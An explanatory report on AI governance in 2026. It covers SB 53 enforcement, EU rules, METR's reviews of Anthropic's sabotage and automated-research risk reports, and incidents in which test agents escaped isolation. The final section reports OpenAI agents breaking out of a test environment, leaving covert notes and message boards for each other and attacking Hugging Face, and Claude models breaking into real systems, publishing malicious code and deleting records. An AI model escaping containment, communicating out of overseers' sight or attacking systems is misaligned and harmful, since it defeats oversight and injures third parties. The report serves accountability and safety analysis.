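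Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Mowshowitz writes that a fine of a few million dollars would not justify delaying a release by even a day. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law might harm it more than the fine, for example if it lost the trust of customers or legislators.

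An outsider such as Midas can compare the published documents, publish its conclusions and complain to the attorney general. It cannot demand OpenAI's internal reports, sue for a breach of SB 53 or make the attorney general investigate. Midas could establish that OpenAI had not met the requirement, as Midas read it, mostly because OpenAI had said so in its system card. If OpenAI had disclosed less there, Midas would have had less basis for a complaint. Mowshowitz notes that the law in effect punishes OpenAI for making a good commitment and for being honest about not having met it.

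### What the authorities have done

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about whether the complaint has merit, because the office may be investigating, may have found no violation, or may have decided that a dispute over one clause would make a bad first case.

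California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in. The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, but in the complaint the California Attorney General's Office makes a similar allegation, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. The office also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an official with the power to demand documents had trouble getting them, so an outsider who can only ask has little chance.

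Four days earlier, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), non-profits including Public Citizen had asked a court for orders against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law, but not under SB 53, if they show they lost money or property. If the case gets far enough, the non-profits could demand documents through discovery, as in the consumer-protection suits over ChatGPT.

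In September, Midas also alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). These allegations concern a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May and names as its framework under SB 53. Its four risk categories are hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Midas says that OpenAI should have rated its later models by the framework's risk tiers, but that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such ratings. It considers the missing assessment of loss of control especially serious.

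OpenAI again told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance. It said that the *Preparedness Framework*, under which it did assess these models, remains the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices fit specific laws. The newer document partly supports this defence. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", defines no tiers for manipulation, and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. But OpenAI also writes that its report on each model includes the results of its risk assessments. If it rated Astra for loss of control, publishing the rating would answer much of the complaint. Otherwise, it should be able to explain why a rating was impracticable for a model whose predecessor had just escaped a test environment.

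The May document also complicates the February case because it does not state which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 between January and May. If it was the *Preparedness Framework*, the disputed clause was legally binding when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Otherwise, the company may have broken a promise without breaking this part of the law. Press coverage reflects the confusion, with Nolan describing the commitments as legally binding in February and the *Preparedness Framework* as voluntary in July.

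### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is designed much like SB 53. The EU gives regulators more power. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models, and OpenAI has signed the voluntary Code of Practice that goes with it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
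|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | Companies must disclose it but need not arrange it | Much the same as California | Code calls for independent evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Who can demand information | Attorney general, by subpoena | Attorney general, by subpoena | European Commission, which can also evaluate the model itself |
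| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What an outsider can do | Complain to the attorney general | Complain to the attorney general | Complain to the Commission; businesses that build on the model have a formal right to do so |

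The Commission's powers suit a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. It could ask OpenAI for its autonomy tests and its analysis of the safeguards, and fine the company for incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents were not enough, it could demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission must protect trade secrets, though, so the public might learn only the outcome.

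The code's rule on outside evaluation has two main exceptions. A company does not need independent evaluators if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Because there are few evaluators, the second exception could become important. In its own framework, OpenAI is vaguer than the code, writing only that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators.

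### When the company can rewrite the rules

Even a perfect check of whether a company followed its framework has limited value if the company can change the framework whenever it likes. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and disclose the change weeks later, while still complying with the law. Until then, anyone relying on the old version would not know that it had been replaced.

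A framework can also have exceptions written into it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Company leaders can also reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That conclusion may be too sweeping as a prediction of what OpenAI will do, but it is a useful warning about the limits of the company's written commitments.

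Companies can keep their detailed promises separate from their legal ones. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thinner compliance framework with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. OpenAI's two documents are now split in a similar way. The *Frontier Governance Framework* omits the instruction about misalignment safeguards that caused the February dispute, so Midas might have no legal basis for the same complaint today.

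In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. This pressure is a serious argument for softer promises, because a rule that heavily penalizes a company for an honest finding can bias the finding. But if the company no longer has to act on a bad result, outsiders have much less assurance that it will. It would be better for someone other than the company to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

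The Future of Life Institute found the same trend elsewhere when it gathered evidence on nine companies for its July 2026 AI Safety Index. According to KQED, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines. Anyone who has saved the old policies can check this by comparing them with the new ones. But the comparison doesn't show what companies actually do. In August, for example, OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

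Gallagher gives two examples of companies that kept a rule but, in Midas's view, did not follow it. In August 2025 xAI set a limit of 50% on a benchmark that measures how often a model lies, and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode without publishing new risk evaluations, although its framework calls for evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first replied that its earlier evaluations applied, and later said it had run additional ones. The xAI case is easier for an outsider to judge, because a numerical limit leaves less to interpret than the word "material".

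### Third-party compliance reviews

One proposed remedy is to have an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper published by the think tank GovAI, argues that such reviews could increase compliance and give the company's leaders and outsiders more assurance. It addresses six questions: who could conduct the review, what information they could consider, how they could assess compliance, what they could disclose, how their findings could guide the company's decisions, and when the review could take place. For each question, the paper evaluates several options and suggests a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version.

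A reviewer inside OpenAI in February 2026 could have learned things that Midas could not: how many employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex and for what, whether the Safety Advisory Group had discussed the misalignment clause, and what the group had seen on autonomy. The most useful evidence would probably be the date when staff first wrote down the narrower reading. OpenAI's account of what it had always meant would be convincing if that reading appeared in internal documents from 2025, but would look like an excuse if the reading first appeared in the week of the release.

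A review before each release could stop a violation, but might delay the model by weeks. An annual review would cost less, but would find a violation only after customers and staff had used the model for months. A reasonable compromise would be a short check whenever a model crosses a new threshold, as GPT-5.3-Codex did, and a fuller review every year.

Reviewers would also need a rule for unclear wording, or the company could win every dispute by explaining afterwards what it meant. They could hold the company to the reading an informed outsider would find most natural, unless it had published a different one before the decision. OpenAI would probably have lost under that rule, since it published its clarification on the day of the release. It could have avoided this by amending the framework a month earlier.

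The paper acknowledges that reviews cost money, expose confidential information to more people, and can damage a company's reputation. It says practices from other industries would probably reduce these problems only partly. While reviews are voluntary, a company that agrees to one and fails may look worse than a rival that refused. A law requiring all large developers to undergo reviews would remove that disadvantage, but SB 53 contains no such requirement.

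A review also cannot improve a weak framework. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is easy to satisfy, and wants substantive minimum standards as well. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good standards, so a law that leaves the content to companies may be better for now. A third option is the arrangement used in financial reporting, where an expert body writes the accounting rules under a government regulator's supervision. AI has no equivalent body yet. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

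## METR's reviews of company risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Since October 2025, Anthropic has let METR review several of its safety arguments, although neither California nor the federal government requires AI companies to submit such arguments for outside review. METR's reviewers read material that the public cannot see, then publish an opinion on whether the company's conclusions follow from it. They have agreed more readily with Anthropic's conclusions about the level of risk than with its reasoning.

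### The pilot of October 2025

The first review was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own against its developers' wishes. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". They considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might do damage, such as poisoning the training data of later models or copying themselves out of the company. They argued mainly that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

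According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. It also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions the report's argument was likely to depend on, though it could not publish the answers.

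Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages to be removed from the public version. These were fairly small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models. METR thought commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse justified the removals on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every removal, so readers know that nothing is missing elsewhere.

METR agreed that the sabotage risk from both models was low. Its main objection was that a model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing out reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, but that argument is less reassuring for more capable models.

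An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version, which followed several revisions of Anthropic's report, lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. A drawback of settling objections in private is that readers see a better argument than the one the company first thought good enough. METR (2026) was more open in March, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the February version and a revised one, and explained how the two reviews differed.

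Besides reviewing arguments, METR has tested some of Anthropic's safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had only read Anthropic's description of those systems would probably have missed these vulnerabilities.

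### An inadequate argument, May 2026

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR wrote in a review published on 8 May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of the problem was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how the company had framed them, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. For example, suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and none says yes. Even if they all answer honestly, about 14% of the staff could still believe that it could. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", which can matter in a survey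 this small.

The other flaw was in Anthropic's reasoning, which concentrated on full automation. METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before it replaced the researchers, and that this might be dangerous too.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but better evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Considering this later evidence was sensible, but it also means that Anthropic's published case for the claim was not good enough when it released the model, and that later events happened to support the claim.

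The February report raised a secrecy problem that the pilot had not. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished internal test suites and monitoring but made no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR therefore did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A company can avoid questions about its redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report from the start.

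### The August 2026 report, public and private

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models now score so well on its best tests that the tests can no longer measure progress.

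In the report, Anthropic also admitted to a gap in a safeguard. The company has filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap during those eleven months. METR's two published reviews of the August report deal with other sections. Even a review of the right section might not have found the gap earlier. Finding it required looking at the logs, and a reviewer who checks whether an argument holds together will usually accept the statement that a filter is on.

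Outside review of the rest of the report was also optional. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could request an external review but had not done so.

METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review. METR reports that, after feedback from the company, it made small wording changes and improved its methodology but did not change its conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, though knowing that a company has a veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it. Readers also might not hear about a review that a company vetoed.

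Outsiders now know of one difference between the public and private versions, in the section on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

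Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", accurately reflected its best guess. But a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 as 1.97, and would not have guessed that the company considered a figure above two plausible. None of the usual reasons for secrecy explains this wording very well. "Roughly two" would have given rivals hardly any more information.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's own policy has a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version. The threshold is met when two conditions hold:

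1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A safety framework ties safeguards to thresholds, so a company that places itself just under a threshold has less to do. An early-warning threshold should also give the company time to prepare, and faster progress shortens that time. Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away at the current pace, and the security needed to contain it takes eighteen months to build. The company would finish six months early. If the pace doubled, the capability would arrive after one year, six months before the security was ready.

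METR's review of 5 November found that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed this threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arises. A second opinion was still useful, because the company had both set the threshold and judged that it had not reached it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the larger of its two November reports on the same day, its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had far more access for this study than for any earlier review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees to work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, and that they held about fifteen interviews.

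METR's reviewers saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures for computing power and staff numbers, surveys of employees, and forecasts for a future model. The date on which each model became available to most employees was one of the most useful items, because METR could use it to place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

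Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it could not check a score by rerunning the test, though it could question the people who had produced the score.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and wrote that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

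The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range better reflects what the benchmarks show by themselves.

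Including unreleased models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a reader who sees only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe. But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that its index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

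METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

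Cotra concludes from the report that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study, did not see the unredacted version, and writes that the opinion is her own. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public.

METR's phrase for the July models, "plausibly crossed", still seems more accurate than "crossed". METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. If Anthropic had a slow stretch in that period, as METR thinks possible, its fastest earlier rate was above the average and the true ratio is below two. The second condition creates a similar doubt, because if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have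 raised it by a factor of about 1.8. However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and that condition may well have been met by the time the company wrote the S-1.

### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November reports, and it used this right to remove most of METR's best evidence from the larger report. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

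Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His argument for the redactions is stronger here than it would be for a failure rate or an incident log, because the study was about what speeds up AI research. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, whereas in the pilot it had looked at the redactions and called them reasonable.

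METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra writes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were also removed. Readers therefore have to trust METR on why research has sped up and whether it will keep accelerating, which are the parts of the report that matter most for judging what safeguards the company will need next year.

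They also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of its data, and METR could only partly check this. Having fifteen people describe the same trend helps guard against a misleading spreadsheet, but it doesn't protect against a company that is determined to mislead.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence may therefore not all support the same conclusion.

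Cotra's post contains a rough check that needs none of the redacted material. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If the growth of computing power has not sped up, doubling the overall rate requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. New algorithms require both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace depends on the square root of their product, so going two to three times as fast with the same experiments takes about four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to around ten times, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

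In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. The match with the calculation proves little. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, which is one reason METR had criticised the February survey. The calculation also starts from METR's estimate of a doubling, so it can show that the number is not absurd but cannot confirm it.

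Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could read the full report in private, which would answer most of McCandlish's objection. But companies do not always hand over the documents demanded of them, as California's complaint about OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas suggests.

### The terms of access

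In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would verify that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

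On 15 October Anthropic announced that the access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

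The publication terms, quoted in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), are a clear improvement on the earlier ones. Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

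The table compares these terms with those of METR's other work.

| Work | What the company could do to METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, with no editorial control | METR reported no further redactions important to its conclusions, except where it noted them |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit it | METR signed off the final text |
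| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | No veto, no redactions |
| The two reports of 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | In the larger report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Access agreement, announced October 2026 | Redact only in narrow categories set in advance | No completed risk assessment by early December |

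Although the November reports came out after Anthropic announced the new agreement in October, METR had started the study in August, under terms that gave Anthropic a much wider right to redact. Some of what Anthropic removed would presumably fall under the new categories too, since a study of training could easily include details of a model's architecture. A trend in benchmark scores would be harder to fit into them. The first risk assessment that METR completes under the new terms will show how narrow the categories are in practice.

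Anthropic has a legitimate interest in how well outsiders protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

The summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests shows how an outside evaluation can look more independent than it is. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could edit before it appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR based its assessment mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of API access. The summary lists these sources, but METR disclosed Anthropic's chance to edit the text in a note above the summary on METR's website, so a customer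 who read only the system card might not have known about it.

### The pilot with four companies

METR had tried a different arrangement in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes it as a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, covering 16 February to 16 March. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to METR's announcement, which is reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could go into the public one.

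A large advantage of this approach over reviewing a company's own risk report is that METR chose the questions and could ask four companies the same ones. A company that writes its own report can leave out topics it would rather not discuss.

In return, each company decided which of its non-public evidence the public could see. A company could not edit METR's conclusions, but it could withhold the evidence behind one it disliked. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it, but readers cannot check this themselves.

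Such terms are defensible for a first attempt, since there might have been no report without them. But they would be a bad model for a permanent system, because a company that is doing badly has the most reason to withhold evidence. A simple change would be for METR to list the kinds of evidence that each company refused to let it publish.

### How independent METR is

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens (credit for running their models). The tokens have some value to METR because it uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In the November study, it used them mostly to analyse data.

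The tokens probably give companies little influence over METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and could buy its own. But METR cannot buy access to Anthropic's internal records. An evaluator whose most important work depends on a company's invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if no money changes hands.

Personal ties are a more common complaint. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) credits METR for its candour but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. Gyges writes that under the standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic,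 because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some outside evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider advanced AI a grave danger. An evaluator too friendly with Anthropic might understate the risk, while one committed to the view that AI is dangerous might overstate it. METR could have both biases, and they might not cancel out.

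METR called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, found a counting error that favoured the company, and contradicted the company's public position on the threshold. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to do all three. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the November estimate did not simply repeat what the team already believed. Sceptics can answer that METR ultimately agreed in the pilot, in May and in November that the risk was low or very low. That agreement is consistent both with the risk being low and with a reviewer's reluctance to embarrass a friend.

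Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and no authority. Six people cannot follow everything in a company of Anthropic's size, and METR has other work, including assessments at OpenAI and an investigation of the July 2026 break-in. More money and more evaluators could reduce the staffing problem. Anthropic has already engaged SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and Accenture.

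METR's lack of authority is harder to fix. Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners and must answer their questions. METR cannot compel Anthropic to produce a document, fine it, or stop it from training a model. Gyges considers the comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. That goes too far, given that Anthropic has let METR publish findings it would surely have preferred to keep out of the news. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission, which the company can withdraw at any time.

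## Claims that test systems were isolated, and the 2026 break-ins

Reviewers of a risk report usually have to take the company's word that its most dangerous tests run on machines cut off from the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted within ten days of each other that their test machines had not been cut off. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems through an internet connection that Anthropic thought did not exist. Other safeguards had been switched off for these tests, so isolation was the main protection left.

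### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared store inside OpenAI's network, and flaws in that store gave them a way out. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, except for the date Hugging Face cut the agents off, which comes from Hugging Face's own timeline, as relayed in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

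| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the store to reach the internet | At about this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run take control of the store | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. On-call staff trace the activity to the test and advise that it need not stop |
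| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks the store offline. OpenAI rebuilds it, blocks the known routes and resumes testing | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI, apparently |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which cuts off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The public |
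| 19–20 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI investigates and connects its tests with the incident at Hugging Face | OpenAI, after an alert |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, but some of OpenAI's staff had seen the isolation fail weeks earlier. If "isolated" means having no route to the internet, it was wrong to call the test systems isolated from 26 May, eight weeks before OpenAI told the public. The narrower belief that the rebuilt store was secure was also false, and it lasted from 8 July until the alert on 19 July.

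Settling the question took both companies' records. Among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. But a human thief working through OpenAI's machines could have left the same clue, and only OpenAI's transcripts could show that the agents had acted without human direction. Customers and academic testers could not have found out, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never offered to the public.

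### Anthropic's tests with an outside partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Some of Anthropic's hacking tests came from Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. In these tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no access to the internet, but the machines were connected to it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the company's later assessment give these dates.

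| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first report |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its transcripts and stops all hacking tests the same day |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations, but reaches only two |
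| 30 July | It publishes its first report |
| August | While assembling transcripts for METR, it finds a set that the search missed. These include the January incident |

Anthropic was the first to discover the break-ins, and neither of the two organisations it reached had detected anything. In one incident, Claude published harmful code on a public software registry. The registry's security system removed the code after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The registry detected that the code was malicious, but apparently not that it came from an AI company's test.

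An outsider would therefore have had almost no way to trace these incidents to Anthropic, which deserves some credit for disclosing them anyway. When OpenAI went public, Hugging Face already knew about the connection, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent.

The false belief lasted about six months, from January at the latest until 23 July. Anthropic attributes it to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew that the machines were online. It acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped. Anthropic has published nothing that shows which company was supposed to do the checking, though the contract and emails between the two might show this.

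Anthropic added the January incident and also had to correct its first report. In July it wrote that one model had got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the later assessment, Anthropic states that this model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

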